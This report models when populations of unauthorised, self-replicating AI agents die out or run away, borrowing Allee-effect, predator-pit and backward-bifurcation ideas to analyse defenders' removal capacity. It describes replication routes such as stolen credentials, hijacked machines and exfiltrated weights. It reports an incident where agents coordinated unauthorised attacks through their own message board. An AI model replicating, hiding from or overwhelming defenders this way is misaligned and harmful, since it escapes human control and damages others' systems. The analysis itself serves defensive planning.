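# Tipping points and bistability in models of rogue AI growth

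## How gains and losses set the size of a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run without authorisation and can add more agents to the group. An agent is a program that uses a trained model, usually a large language model, to carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. A single rogue agent lasts until its computing budget runs out or somebody switches it off, but a group can continue indefinitely if it gains agents faster than it loses them. Simple growth models, most of them from ecology, describe when gains exceed losses.

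In some of these models, the kind of agent and the level of defence alone determine whether the population dies back or grows. In others, the outcome also depends on the population's starting size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe a model of each kind in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They present their work as theoretical, since nobody has yet seen a population of agents take off, and they do not claim that it is quantitatively precise.

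The ecological ideas are much older. Warder Clyde Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone, and ecologists now use the term "Allee effect" wherever individuals do better in larger numbers. The idea that one set of conditions might allow several stable states came later. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, trace it to Richard Lewontin in 1969 and credit Robert May's 1977 work with the related question of how a changing environment affects such states.

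### What counts as a unit

Crawley and Tanaka define a unit as one active AI system that can contribute to later attempts to add units. The population size, N, is the number of units at a given time. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) doesn't increase N until the copy runs as a working agent. Similarly, hacking a server doesn't increase N until an agent on it joins the effort. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system.

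This strict way of counting has precedents. Some models of botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out, distinguish machines that an attacker has compromised from those that have joined the network. Tests of AI replication likewise check whether a new copy can repeat the whole process itself. A looser count would overstate growth, because an agent that copied its files to a hundred machines could be counted as a hundred new agents even if none of the machines ran them.

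Existing units might add new ones by using stolen credentials to run more agents on somebody else's account with an AI company, or by taking over computers and installing a model whose weights are public. They might also smuggle out the weights of a private model and run those, or recruit agents that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka classify the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as recruitment. In that incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems through a message board they had made themselves. New units can also arrive without help from existing ones, through a fresh leak or escape. The rate of these arrivals, in units per week, is the inflow, σ.

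Losses come from friction and suppression. Friction is the loss that occurs without any action by defenders, as budgets run out, access expires and coordination takes up time. It continues even if nobody has noticed the population. Suppression is the removal of units by defenders, who find agents and shut them down or revoke their permissions. It depends on how many units defenders can deal with at once.

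### The rate equation and its graph

Let g stand for the net growth rate, meaning gains from the units' own work minus friction, per unit per week, and let S(N) stand for the number of units that defenders remove each week from a population of size N. Then

dN/dt = σ + gN − S(N).

The left-hand side is how fast the size changes, in units per week. The rate g may depend on N, and most of the interesting behaviour comes from this dependence or from the shape of S(N).

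We can see how the population changes without solving this equation by plotting dN/dt on the vertical axis against N on the horizontal. The population grows where the curve is above zero and shrinks where it is below. The curve crosses zero at an equilibrium, a population size at which gains and losses balance.

An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses from positive to negative as N increases, because a population slightly below the crossing grows back to it and one slightly above shrinks back. If the curve crosses from negative to positive, the equilibrium is unstable, because a population slightly below the crossing shrinks further and one slightly above grows further.

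The textbook chapter *Saddle-node bifurcation in a two-sexes population growth model* applies the method to animals that must find mates. The population shrinks at low numbers because partners rarely meet, grows at intermediate numbers, and shrinks again at high numbers because of crowding. The curve therefore has a stable equilibrium at zero, an unstable one in the middle and a stable one at the top. Populations that start below the middle equilibrium die out, and those that start above it settle at the top one. The slope rule holds only for models in which a single quantity changes, so a model in which both size and capability change needs more than one curve.

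Ecologists often plot growth per individual, which is dN/dt divided by N. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the curve still crosses zero at the same positive population sizes. *How Hives Collapse*, a study of honey-bee colonies, interprets its curves this way: below the lower crossing, a hive has too few bees to establish itself, and at the upper crossing, deaths overtake recruitment.

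### Units that act alone

In the simplest case every unit works by itself. During an interval of length τ, each one makes a single attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members. A population of N units then gains κqN and loses μN per interval, so

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

Inflow is zero here, and μ lumps friction and suppression together. The solution is exponential,

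N(t) = N(0) exp[(κq − μ)t/τ],

and the sign of κq − μ decides everything. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks if q falls short of it.

Take κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and, for convenience, τ = 1 week. The threshold for q is then 0.2. Consider agents that succeed in 15% of attempts and agents that succeed in 25%:

| Starting size | Weekly gains and losses at the start, q = 0.15 | Size after 20 weeks | Weekly gains and losses at the start, q = 0.25 | Size after 20 weeks |
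|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.5, −2 | 3.7 | +2.5, −2 | 27 |
| 1,000 | +150, −200 | 368 | +250, −200 | 2,718 |
| 100,000 | +15,000, −20,000 | 36,788 | +25,000, −20,000 | 271,828 |

A larger population has proportionally larger gains and losses, so the less capable agents shrink by the same proportion whether there are ten of them or a hundred thousand, and the more capable ones multiply by the same factor. The threshold for growth depends on capability (through q), the yield of a success (κ) and the hazards of the environment (μ), not on population size. If μ is at least as large as κ, even agents that never fail cannot grow in number.

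If this model were right, safety testing would be fairly easy, because a laboratory could measure q on a single agent, estimate κ and μ, and predict what ten thousand such agents would do. Crawley and Tanaka introduce the independent case mainly as a baseline for comparison with collaborating agents. Biologists use a similar baseline. For example, *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities* takes constant growth per cell as its null model and reports deviations that suggest an Allee effect.

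The equation leaves out chance, which matters when there are only a few units. If each success adds one unit, and gains and losses occur independently for each unit at the rates above, the standard formula for birth-and-death processes gives a probability of 0.8ⁿ that a population of n units eventually dies out when q = 0.25. That probability is 80% for one unit, about 11% for ten, and close to zero for thirty. Larger populations are therefore less likely to die out by chance, even though expected growth per unit is positive at every size and no particular size marks a boundary.

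Holding κ and μ constant is also a substantive assumption. A constant κ means that compute, credentials and recruitable agents do not run short as the population grows, and a constant μ means that units do not become easier to detect. If resources do run short or units do become easier to detect, growth per unit falls as N rises. This can cap the population, but it cannot by itself create a minimum size that the population must exceed before it grows.

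### Two outcomes under the same conditions

For that, the growth curve needs a different shape. Here is one chosen for easy arithmetic, with no claim to realism:

dN/dt = 5 − 0.2N + 0.001N².

Inflow adds five units a week. Apart from inflow, a very small population loses about a fifth of its units a week, and each additional unit raises growth per unit by 0.001. The formula does not specify the cause of this increase. Defenders might be able to remove only so many units a week, or agents might succeed more often when they work together.

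This curve crosses zero going down at about 29 units and going up at about 171. A population that starts at zero grows to 29 and stays there, and one that starts at 150 shrinks to 29. At this low equilibrium, rogue agents keep appearing, but others are lost just as fast. A population that starts at 200 grows at an increasing rate until something outside the model stops it, such as a shortage of computers. The unstable equilibrium at 171 is the critical size, and the sizes above it form the runaway branch.

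A model is bistable if the same conditions can lead to two different long-run outcomes, depending on the population's starting size. Strictly, both outcomes must be stable equilibria, as in the mate-finding model, which has an upper limit. This report also uses the term when the population either settles at a low equilibrium or grows without limit, because models of early growth often have no upper limit.

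Near the critical size, a population changes slowly at first, whether it is growing or shrinking. With the curve above, a population of 160 initially loses 1.4 units a week and a population of 180 initially gains 1.4. An observer with only a rough count could not tell which of them was heading for containment.

The general condition follows from the way one reads the graph. Growth per unit, with inflow counted in, is

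σ/N + g − S(N)/N.

A positive low equilibrium can exist beside a runaway branch only if this quantity falls through zero as N increases, then rises through zero and stays positive. The downward crossing is the stable low equilibrium, and the upward crossing is the critical size. When inflow is zero, the low equilibrium can be at N = 0, and then only the upward crossing is necessary. Populations below the critical size shrink to nothing and larger ones grow, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

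When growth per individual rises with population size, it creates a tipping point only if it starts below zero. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, uses this condition to distinguish strong from weak Allee effects. Under a weak effect, growth per individual still rises with numbers, but it is positive even at extremely low densities, so there is no critical size. Agents that help each other therefore may not create a tipping point. If a single agent's gains already exceed its losses, help from others only speeds up growth.

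Losses proportional to size cannot produce the required shape on their own. If the independent model with q = 0.15 also has an inflow of two units a week, growth per unit becomes 2/N − 0.05. This falls steadily as N increases and crosses zero only once, at 40 units, so there is one stable equilibrium and no runaway branch. The equilibrium rises to 200 units at q = 0.19 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.2. Above 0.2, every population grows. Containment therefore fails at a definite level of capability, but there is no level at which two outcomes are possible. For two outcomes to be possible at the same level, either gains per unit must rise with size or losses per unit must fall with it, over some range and by enough to turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

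Most nonlinear population models in the literature rest on negative feedback, in which greater density lowers fertility, survival or growth, as *Backward bifurcations and strong Allee effects in matrix models* notes. A claim that a rogue AI population is bistable therefore needs an argument that some mechanism favours large numbers, and the fact that agents can make more agents is not enough to show this.

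### Two meanings of "tipping point"

In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) trace the phrase to studies of racial segregation, the earliest use they could find. There it described the conditions under which white residents rapidly left neighbourhoods in US cities in the 1950s. Scientists have since given it two narrower, incompatible meanings. Some use it for an unstable equilibrium, a state beyond which the system runs away. Others use it for a critical level of some external condition, at which the present state stops being stable. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington picture the system as a ball in a hollow, where one can either push the ball over the rim or reshape the ground until the hollow is gone.

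Both can happen on the curve above. Suppose the population is at its low equilibrium of 29 and a leak adds 150 units at once. The population is now 179, which is above the critical size, so it keeps growing even though the agents, the defences and the regular inflow have not changed. A leak of 100 units would have raised it only to 129, below the critical size, and it would have shrunk back towards 29.

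Suppose instead that no sudden leak occurs but the regular inflow rises slowly. At nine units a week, the low equilibrium has risen to about 68 and the critical size has dropped to about 132. At ten a week, the two meet at 100 units and vanish. This is the fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation. Above ten a week, the curve lies entirely above zero, so even a population that starts from nothing eventually runs away. A gain in capability or a cut in defenders' budgets could move the curve in the same way.

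The two routes also work together. As the inflow rises from five units a week to nine, the sudden leak needed to tip the population shrinks from about 141 units to about 63. A gradual change in conditions can therefore go unnoticed until an ordinary accident is enough to tip the population.

The two kinds of tipping differ in how much warning they give. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and van Nes and colleagues point out that observers can potentially detect this slowing before the change comes. In the example, a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 7 weeks when the inflow is five a week, and in 16 weeks when it is nine. A sudden push across the critical size doesn't follow a loss of stability, so there is no such slowing to detect.

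Growth can be slow even past the fold. With an inflow of eleven units a week, the population's growth slows to one unit a week as it passes 100, and it takes about 80 weeks to get from zero to 200. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that an ecosystem that has in effect already tipped may change slowly enough for quick action to rescue it.

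Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish tipping at a bifurcation, such as the fold, from tipping caused by random noise and tipping caused by conditions changing too fast for the system to follow. Noise can push the population size across the threshold. Fast change is harder to classify, because the threshold can move past the population before the population adjusts, even though a stable low state may exist at every moment.

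A factor is part of the state if it responds quickly to changes in the system, and part of the conditions if it doesn't. In an example from Beisner and colleagues, fishing pressure is a fixed condition if boats go out regardless of the stock, but part of the changing system if they respond quickly to it. Defenders' effort against rogue agents can be treated either way. If a security team works at the same strength whatever the number of agents, its effort is a condition and a single growth curve is enough. If the team expands within days of a surge, population size and effort change together, and a critical size read off a curve with fixed effort may be too low.

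## When suppression has a fixed capacity

Defenders can create a critical size without meaning to if the fraction of the population they can remove falls as it grows. Suppose a security team can shut down at most 100 rogue agents a week. That is 50% of a population of 200, but only 0.5% of a population of 20,000. This can happen even if the agents don't cooperate or become more capable.

Whether it does happen depends on how the number of removals changes with N.

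### Four removal rules

| Rule | Units removed per week | Removal per unit as N grows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | cN | Constant | No critical size |
| Limited by capacity | SN/(H + N) | Falls | Critical size possible |
| Weak against small, hidden populations | SN²/(H² + N²) | Rises, then falls | Critical size possible |
| Accelerating | bN² | Rises | No critical size and no runaway |

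Here c and b are constants, S is the most units defenders can remove per week, and H is the population size at which they remove units at half that rate. In the examples below, the net growth rate g is 0.08 at every size, so an unsuppressed population grows by about 8% a week.

Proportional removal might come from an automatic scanner that checks every machine on a network equally often. With c = 0.2 and an inflow of four units a week, the population settles at about 33, whatever its starting size. As with agents that work alone, the model has a threshold in capability but not in population size.

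Removal accelerates as a population grows if larger populations are easier to find. These generate more traffic and more unexplained bills, and each agent that defenders catch may lead them to others. With b = 0.0004 and no inflow, any population ends up at 200 units. A higher g raises that level, but no value of g produces a runaway, because removal per unit eventually exceeds any fixed growth rate. The rule can't hold at every size, since it would require 40,000 removals a week against 10,000 units. In a real defence of this kind, removal must level off at some point, after which it follows the rule for hidden populations.

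Gascoigne and Lipcius (2004) worked through the same cases for predators and prey in *Allee effects driven by predation*. They compared the standard curves for how much a predator eats as prey become more common. If consumption rises and then levels off, each prey animal is in most danger when prey are scarce, and the prey population can have a threshold below which it dies out. If the curve is S-shaped, predators largely ignore scarce prey and there is no such threshold, but predation can hold prey at a low, stable level, sometimes called a "predator pit".

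The pit has an upper edge, though, and a population that starts beyond it keeps growing. The rule for hidden populations therefore produces a critical size, but not a strong Allee effect, because a population that starts below the critical size is contained without ever falling to zero.

### Deriving the capacity-limited model

The formula SN/(H + N) follows from a simple account of how analysts spend their time. Suppose defenders have m analysts. An analyst who is searching finds aN units a week, where a is the share of the rogue population that one analyst would find in a week of uninterrupted searching. Each unit then takes h weeks to investigate and remove. An analyst who removes r units a week spends a fraction rh of the week on removals and has 1 − rh left for searching, so

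r = aN(1 − rh), which gives r = aN/(1 + ahN).

Multiplying by m gives the whole team's removals:

mr = SN/(H + N), with S = m/h and H = 1/(ah).

Gascoigne and Lipcius take this levelling-off curve from C. S. Holling's 1959 work and describe it as typically the most common type. An analyst stops searching while closing a case, as a predator does while handling a catch. If each removal takes an analyst one day, twenty analysts working a five-day week can make at most 100 removals a week, so S = 100. If each would find 1% of the rogue population in a week of searching, H = 500.

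Putting this removal term into the rate equation gives

dN/dt = σ + gN − SN/(H + N).

At an equilibrium the right-hand side is zero. Multiplying through by H + N and collecting terms turns that condition into a quadratic:

gN² − (S − gH − σ)N + σH = 0.

With g and σ positive, it has two distinct positive solutions when S − gH − σ is greater than 2√(gHσ). Moving gH and σ to the other side leaves a perfect square, S > (√(gH) + √σ)², so the condition is

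√S > √(gH) + √σ.

Without inflow, this condition reduces to S/H > g. S/H is the fraction of a very small population that defenders remove each week, so a contained state can exist only if defenders can shrink a small population. Inflow makes the requirement stricter because a steady supply of new units takes up some of the defenders' time.

Now take S = 100, H = 500, σ = 4 and g = 0.08. The condition holds, since √100 is 10 and √40 + √4 is about 8.3. The quadratic simplifies to N² − 700N + 25,000 = 0, and its solutions are about 38 and 662. Substituting them back:

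- At 38 units, inflow and growth add 4 + 3.04 = 7.04 units a week, and defenders remove 3,800/538 = 7.06.
- At 662 units, inflow and growth add 4 + 52.96 = 56.96 units a week, and defenders remove 66,200/1,162 = 56.97.

The small differences come from rounding. Removals exceed additions between the two sizes, so 38 is the stable low equilibrium and 662 is the critical size. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real agents or a real security team.

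At the critical size, the team removes 57 units a week, well short of its maximum of 100, and its analysts still spend 43% of their time searching. If the population grew to 700, additions would exceed removals by nearly two units a week, and the gap would widen from there. The team therefore loses control before it reaches its maximum, when removals stop keeping pace with growth. A manager who looked only at workload would still see spare capacity at that point.

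With no inflow, the low equilibrium is zero and the critical size is S/g − H, or 750 units. This is a strong Allee effect produced entirely by the defence. *Experimental demonstration of population extinction due to a predator-driven Allee effect* reports the same mechanism in water fleas (*Daphnia*) eaten by midge larvae (*Chaoborus*). The water fleas faced higher predation rates when they were scarce, so growth per individual rose with density and sparse populations went extinct faster.

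Evidence from the wild is harder to get, because it requires data on predation rates and prey numbers over a wide range of population sizes. Gascoigne and Lipcius found several clear cases, mostly where people had exploited the prey or introduced the predator. They add two conditions: predation must be the main influence on prey numbers, and the prey must have little refuge from it. Refuge matters for rogue agents too. If some units run where no defender can reach them and gain more than they lose to friction, they will multiply there whatever the value of S.

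### Populations that are hard to find when small

The analysts in that derivation search as well for ten units as for a thousand. Real defenders may not be looking for rogue agents at all until there are enough of them to cause visible trouble, and a few agents on scattered accounts may pass for ordinary software. The S-shaped rule allows for this:

dN/dt = gN − SN²/(H² + N²).

Inflow is zero here. Apart from N = 0, the equilibria satisfy gN² − SN + gH² = 0, so

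N = [S ± √(S² − 4g²H²)]/(2g).

The model has two nonzero equilibria when S > 2gH. The factor of 2 arises because removal per unit, SN/(H² + N²), peaks at S/(2H) when N = H, and defenders can halt growth only if that peak exceeds g.

With S = 100, H = 500 and g = 0.08 as before, 2gH is 80, so the condition holds. The equilibria are at (100 ± 60)/0.16, which gives 250 and 1,000. Growth and removals are both 20 units a week at the first equilibrium and 80 at the second. The population settles at 250 if it starts below 1,000 and grows without limit if it starts above.

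Under the capacity-limited rule, a population without inflow dies out if it starts below 750. Under the rule considered here, by contrast, removal per unit falls towards zero as the population shrinks, so even a handful of units grows to 250 unless they die out by chance first. If defenders remove 200 of the 250, the population will grow back. An inflow of four units a week would raise the contained population to about 331 and lower the critical size to about 910.

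The critical size is higher with the S-shaped formula, 1,000 instead of 750, because with the same S and H that formula gives more removals once N exceeds H. This doesn't mean that hiding helps the defenders. If small populations are harder to find and large ones are no easier to find, the critical size cannot rise.

The equation comes from a study of a forest pest. The spruce budworm is an insect that feeds on balsam fir in eastern North America, and its numbers stay low for decades and then explode. Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, modelled its density B as

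dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²),

where r is the budworm's growth rate when food is plentiful, K is the density that the foliage can feed, β is the ceiling on predation and α sets the density at which predation starts to level off. The ceiling exists because each bird can eat only so much and because territorial behaviour, among other things, limits the number of birds. Predation is weak at low densities because birds have other food. They come across scarce budworms only by accident, and start to search for them once they have learned that the search pays.

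The model can have up to three equilibria above zero. Birds keep the budworm population down at the lowest, and food limits it at the highest. The middle equilibrium is unstable and separates the two outcomes. Ludwig and colleagues chose the formula because it needs few parameters, and they say their conclusions depend on its general shape, not its details.

They explain outbreaks by the forest's growth. Birds search branch by branch, so α increases with the amount of foliage. In a young forest, they can easily search the few branches. As the trees grow, the same birds have more to search, and eventually the low equilibrium disappears and the budworm population jumps to the level set by food. The birds regain control only after the insects have destroyed enough of the forest. Partial control can even prolong an outbreak. The authors connect their model to a "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick,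 where insecticide spraying had left both insects and trees at fairly high levels.

The same could happen to H in the rogue AI model if the number of places to hide grew. With S = 100 and g = 0.08, the contained state vanishes once H passes 625. A 25% increase in the number of accounts and poorly secured machines that defenders must search might be enough to cause this, even if the agents and the team stayed the same.

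Unlike the budworm model, in which the population eventually runs out of food, the rogue AI equation has no upper limit on growth, so it can show where a runaway starts but not where it ends. The budworm model is also only a rough description of budworms. According to *A model of an Outbreak*, an online lecture on a closely related model, the equations reproduce the pattern of outbreaks, but their biological basis is weak because they ignore parasites and diseases.

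### Overloaded hospitals

Epidemiologists arrived at the capacity-limited rule because hospitals can fill up. Classical epidemic models ignore this limit and assume that the number of patients treated is proportional to the number infected. *Backward bifurcation of an epidemic model with treatment* (Wang, 2006) instead makes treatment proportional to the number of infected people up to the health system's capacity, and constant above it.

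Epidemiologists usually judge a disease by its basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. In simple models, a disease dies out if this number is below one. Wang found that when treatment capacity is small, the disease can persist even when the number is below one, because a large outbreak overwhelms the hospitals and patients then stay infectious for longer. Epidemiologists call this a backward bifurcation. Wang also found that low capacity can produce two stable levels of infection under the same conditions. *Stability and bifurcation of an SIS epidemic model with treatment* (2009) reports both results for diseases that people can catch again after recovering.

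*Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment* (Hu, Ma and Ruan, 2012) adds vaccination of newborns and transmission from mother to child. In one of its examples, the reproduction number is about 0.5 while treatment keeps up with cases, and the parameters imply it would be about 2 with no treatment. If the health system can treat less than about 0.06% of the population a day, the model has two more equilibria, both with the disease present. Above that capacity, outbreaks of any size die out.

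Raising the suppression capacity S in the rogue AI model increases the critical size but never removes it, because the rogue population in the equation has no maximum. An epidemic, by contrast, can infect only as many people as there are, so a large enough health system can cope with any outbreak. If available computing power capped the rogue population below the critical size, the runaway branch would disappear from the rogue AI model too.

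Wang's two-part rule also shows how much the exact formula matters. Suppose defenders remove 20% of rogue units a week until they reach 100 removals, and exactly 100 a week after that. This matches the smooth formula for very small populations and has the same ceiling. With g = 0.08 and σ = 4, both versions have two outcomes. The low equilibrium is about 33 instead of 38, but the critical size is 1,200 instead of 662, which is nearly twice as large. Estimating the critical size would therefore require knowing how the fraction removed each week falls as the population grows, as well as the removal rate for small populations and the ceiling.

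A backward bifurcation does not guarantee two stable outcomes. In epidemic models, Song, Du and Lou, in *Different types of backward bifurcations due to density-dependent treatments*, found cases in which the disease still dies out from every starting point, and others in which it either dies out or settles into a repeating cycle. The rogue AI model cannot produce cycles because it tracks only one quantity, but a version that also tracked the defenders' resources might.

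### Overloaded police

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, applied similar reasoning to crime and called the effect "enforcement swamping". As offences become more common, the risk of punishment for each one falls unless enforcement grows just as fast, which he says it generally does not. In his example, 1,000 commuters choose each day between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket, and one attendant can write 100 tickets a day.

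If everybody parks illegally, each driver has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, which makes the expected fine $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10 to park legally. If everybody else parks legally, an offender is sure to be caught and fined $30. Either situation can therefore sustain itself with the same drivers, fine and attendant. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected fine is exactly $10.

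In Bond and Hagerty's (2009) model of law enforcement, multiple equilibria "arise naturally" because the authorities choose their resources in advance and can't expand them afterwards.

The parking example differs from the rogue AI model in how numbers grow. A ticket leaves the driver in place but changes what drivers expect, and they then decide whether to offend. Shutting down a rogue agent removes it, and the others may go on as before. Kleiman's main remedy, concentrating enforcement, works in the car park because drivers respond to the threat. If the attendant always starts at the front, drivers learn that they will certainly get a ticket in the front spaces and stop using them. The attendant can then move further back, and illegal parking eventually stops without any extra staff. Against agents that don't respond to the threat, concentrating enforcement would help only if it increased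 the number removed.

Kleiman also notes that all 1,000 commuters could swamp the attendant again by agreeing to park illegally on the same day. He thinks this unlikely because they would have to hold a meeting or form a conspiracy. His argument applies poorly to AI agents, which coordinated in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

His point about timing carries over better. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that enforcement has more effect before an illicit market grows than after. In the capacity-limited model, raising S from 100 to 110 removes an extra 1.8% of a population of 50 each week, but only 0.7% more of a population of 1,000.

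### If defenders can expand

An obvious objection is that S need not stay fixed. A company that discovers hundreds of rogue agents would move staff from other work, call in outside help and write software to do the job. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the Chinese government responded to rising cases in Beijing by creating a hospital solely for SARS patients. Hu and colleagues say this experience first led researchers to study treatment capacity.

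The derivation from analysts' time makes it possible to compare different improvements. Each row below changes one thing in the original example:

| Change | S | H | Low equilibrium | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 38 | 662 |
| Twice as many analysts | 200 | 500 | 13 | 1,937 |
| Each removal takes half as long | 200 | 1,000 | 35 | 1,415 |
| Each analyst finds units twice as fast | 100 | 250 | 13 | 937 |

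Faster removal barely affects the low equilibrium, because analysts spend most of their time searching when the population is small. Faster searching has a much larger effect there, but it helps less against a large population, where analysts already have plenty of known units to remove. Doubling the number of analysts helps against both small and large populations. All three changes raise the critical size but do not eliminate it.

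Expansion abolishes it only if capacity keeps growing with the population. Let the ceiling be S + sN instead of S, so that each additional rogue unit leads defenders to add s removals a week to their capacity. The equilibrium condition becomes

(g − s)N² − (S − gH − σ)N + σH = 0.

If s is greater than g, this equation has exactly one positive solution, which is stable, and no population runs away. If s is smaller than g, there can still be a critical size, but it is higher. In the example, s = 0.04 raises the critical size from 662 to about 1,363, while s = 0.1 eliminates it and leaves a single equilibrium at about 35. The inequality s > g expresses Kleiman's proviso about enforcement growing as fast as offences.

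For the twenty analysts above, s > 0.08 means adding at least 16 analysts for every 1,000 additional rogue units. This seems achievable for a few thousand units but much less so for a few million. The formula also assumes the new analysts start work at once, and a delay makes the defence weaker than the formula predicts.

Automation could change more than hiring would. If software made each removal almost instant, h would approach zero, S and H would both grow without limit, and the removal term would approach maN, or 0.2N in the example. Removal would then be proportional, with no critical size, and containment would depend on whether defenders find units faster than the units multiply. A ceiling could return if, for example, a person had to approve every shutdown in case the target was a legitimate customer's agent.

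Ecologists distinguish similar responses in predators. Predators may gather where prey are dense, and Gascoigne and Lipcius found that an S-shaped gathering response can remove the extinction threshold that predators' limited appetites would otherwise create. Predator numbers may also rise and fall with prey numbers. McLellan, Serrouya and colleagues (2010) note in *Predator-mediated Allee effects in multi-prey systems* that several earlier studies expected thresholds to be common when the rate at which predators eat levels off as prey become more abundant, particularly if the number of predators does not fall as the prey declines.

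That can happen when predators live mainly on other prey, and McLellan and colleagues argue that models with a single prey species probably oversimplify. Security teams also have other work, which weakens the objection that they can simply expand. Suppose there are always X unrelated incidents open, each as easy to find and as slow to deal with as a rogue unit. By the time-budget argument, removals are then SN/(H + N + X), so the other incidents have the same effect as raising H by X. With the original numbers, the low equilibrium vanishes once X exceeds 300, so a team that can contain rogue agents when it has few other incidents might fail when it has many.

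### Removing many units at once

More fundamentally, defenders may not have to remove units one by one. A cloud company can stop every agent running on an account by closing it, and one software patch can cut off a thousand agents that rely on the same vulnerability for access. If one action can stop any number of units, a ceiling on actions does not limit how many units defenders can remove, and the capacity-limited formula is wrong.

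Suppose that actions like these halve the population from time to time, whatever its size. A very large population loses a negligible fraction to case-by-case removal, so between halvings it grows by about 8% a week and doubles in roughly 8.7 weeks. Over the long run, it grows if the halvings are further apart than that and shrinks if they are closer together, however large it is. Repeated halvings act on average like proportional removal, and frequent enough halvings eliminate the runaway branch.

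How much one action removes depends on how the units gained their resources. If agents run on stolen credentials at a single AI company, that company could shut them down with one decision. If they run a public model on separately hijacked computers, somebody may have to clean those machines one at a time. In a mixed population, the second mass removal would remove a smaller share than the first, because the survivors would be the units that the first could not reach. If the second removed only a fifth of the population, defenders would need another like it about every 2.8 weeks to hold the population steady.

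## When agents are more capable together

An overstretched defence creates a critical size because losses per unit fall as the population grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's main model, defenders are equally effective against populations of every size, and the critical size arises because a large group of agents succeeds more often than a small one at getting the access and computing power that new units need.

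Instead of making separate attempts, all N units work on one shared attempt during each interval of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN units on average, or κ for each existing unit. The fraction of units lost per interval is μ, as before. This gives

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

The population grows if p(N) is above p_crit = μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is below it. The equation for independent units has the same form, with a single unit's fixed chance of success q in place of p(N), so any new behavior comes from how p depends on N.

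### Why a larger group might succeed more often

Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of actions. Agents have to find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and a computer to run it on, set up the new agent and check that it works. Each step has several options, only some of which lead to success. Agents that search deeper can try longer chains of actions.

Suppose each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that still fail. If d is the depth and ρ sets the size of that fraction, then

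dp/dd = ρ(1 − p), which gives 1 − p = (1 − p_ref)e^(−ρ(d − d_ref)).

Here p_ref is the success rate at a tested depth d_ref. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a branching tree doesn't imply this rule. The rule is a simple choice that keeps p between 0 and 1 and makes further gains smaller as p rises.

Depth is expensive, though. If each level multiplies the number of paths by B, the work C required to search to depth d grows roughly as B^d. Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the work:

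d − d_ref = ln(C/C_ref)/ln B.

The last step is to assume that useful work is proportional to the number of units, so that C/C_ref = N/N_ref. For this to hold, agents must search mostly different branches and pass on what they find, perhaps through a shared memory or a central controller. Substituting both relations into the formula for failure gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), with β = ρ/ln B.

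Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). With β = 0.035, this factor is 0.976, so a group twice the size fails only 2.4% less often.

### Where growth begins

At the critical size, p(N) equals p_crit, so

(1 − p_ref)(N_crit/N_ref)^(−β) = 1 − p_crit,

and solving for N_crit gives

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

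In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory has tested groups of up to 16 agents, and groups of 16 succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires a 20% success rate, so failures have to fall from 90% to 80%. With β = 0.035, the critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. This is nearly five doublings from 16, because each doubling of group size removes only 2.4% of failures.

With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, which match this example, a population of 16 shrinks by 10% per interval and one of 100 by about 4%, while one of 10,000 grows by about 8%. The laboratory would see only decline in its tests, although the same agents could multiply if enough of them worked together.

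Growth just above the critical size is slow. A population of 600 takes about 47 intervals to double and another 20 to double again. Even at 10,000 units, joint attempts fail more than 70% of the time.

With no inflow, every population below 463 shrinks towards zero, so this is a strong Allee effect. The threshold requires losses as well as collaboration. If μ were zero, larger groups would still grow faster than smaller ones, but any group that ever succeeded would grow. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* reports that losses have the same effect on microbes that supply each other with nutrients. Cross-feeding alone produces only a weak Allee effect, with no threshold, but it can become a strong one in a culture vessel where a steady flow washes cells out.

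### A very sensitive formula

The exponent 1/β is about 29 when β is 0.035, so small changes in the inputs have large effects on the critical size. Each row below changes one value in the example:

| Change | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0.035, p_ref = 0.10, p_crit = 0.20) | 463 |
| β = 0.025 | about 1,780 |
| β = 0.069 | about 88 |
| p_ref = 0.08 | about 870 |
| p_ref = 0.12 | about 244 |
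| p_crit = 0.15 | about 82 |
| p_crit = 0.30 | about 21,000 |

The two values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to results from a cybersecurity benchmark. The critical size varies twentyfold across that range.

Small improvements in defences or agents have a large effect on the critical size here. With κ = 1, raising the fraction of units lost per interval from 20% to 21% increases the critical size by 43%. If groups of 16 succeeded 11% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall by 27%.

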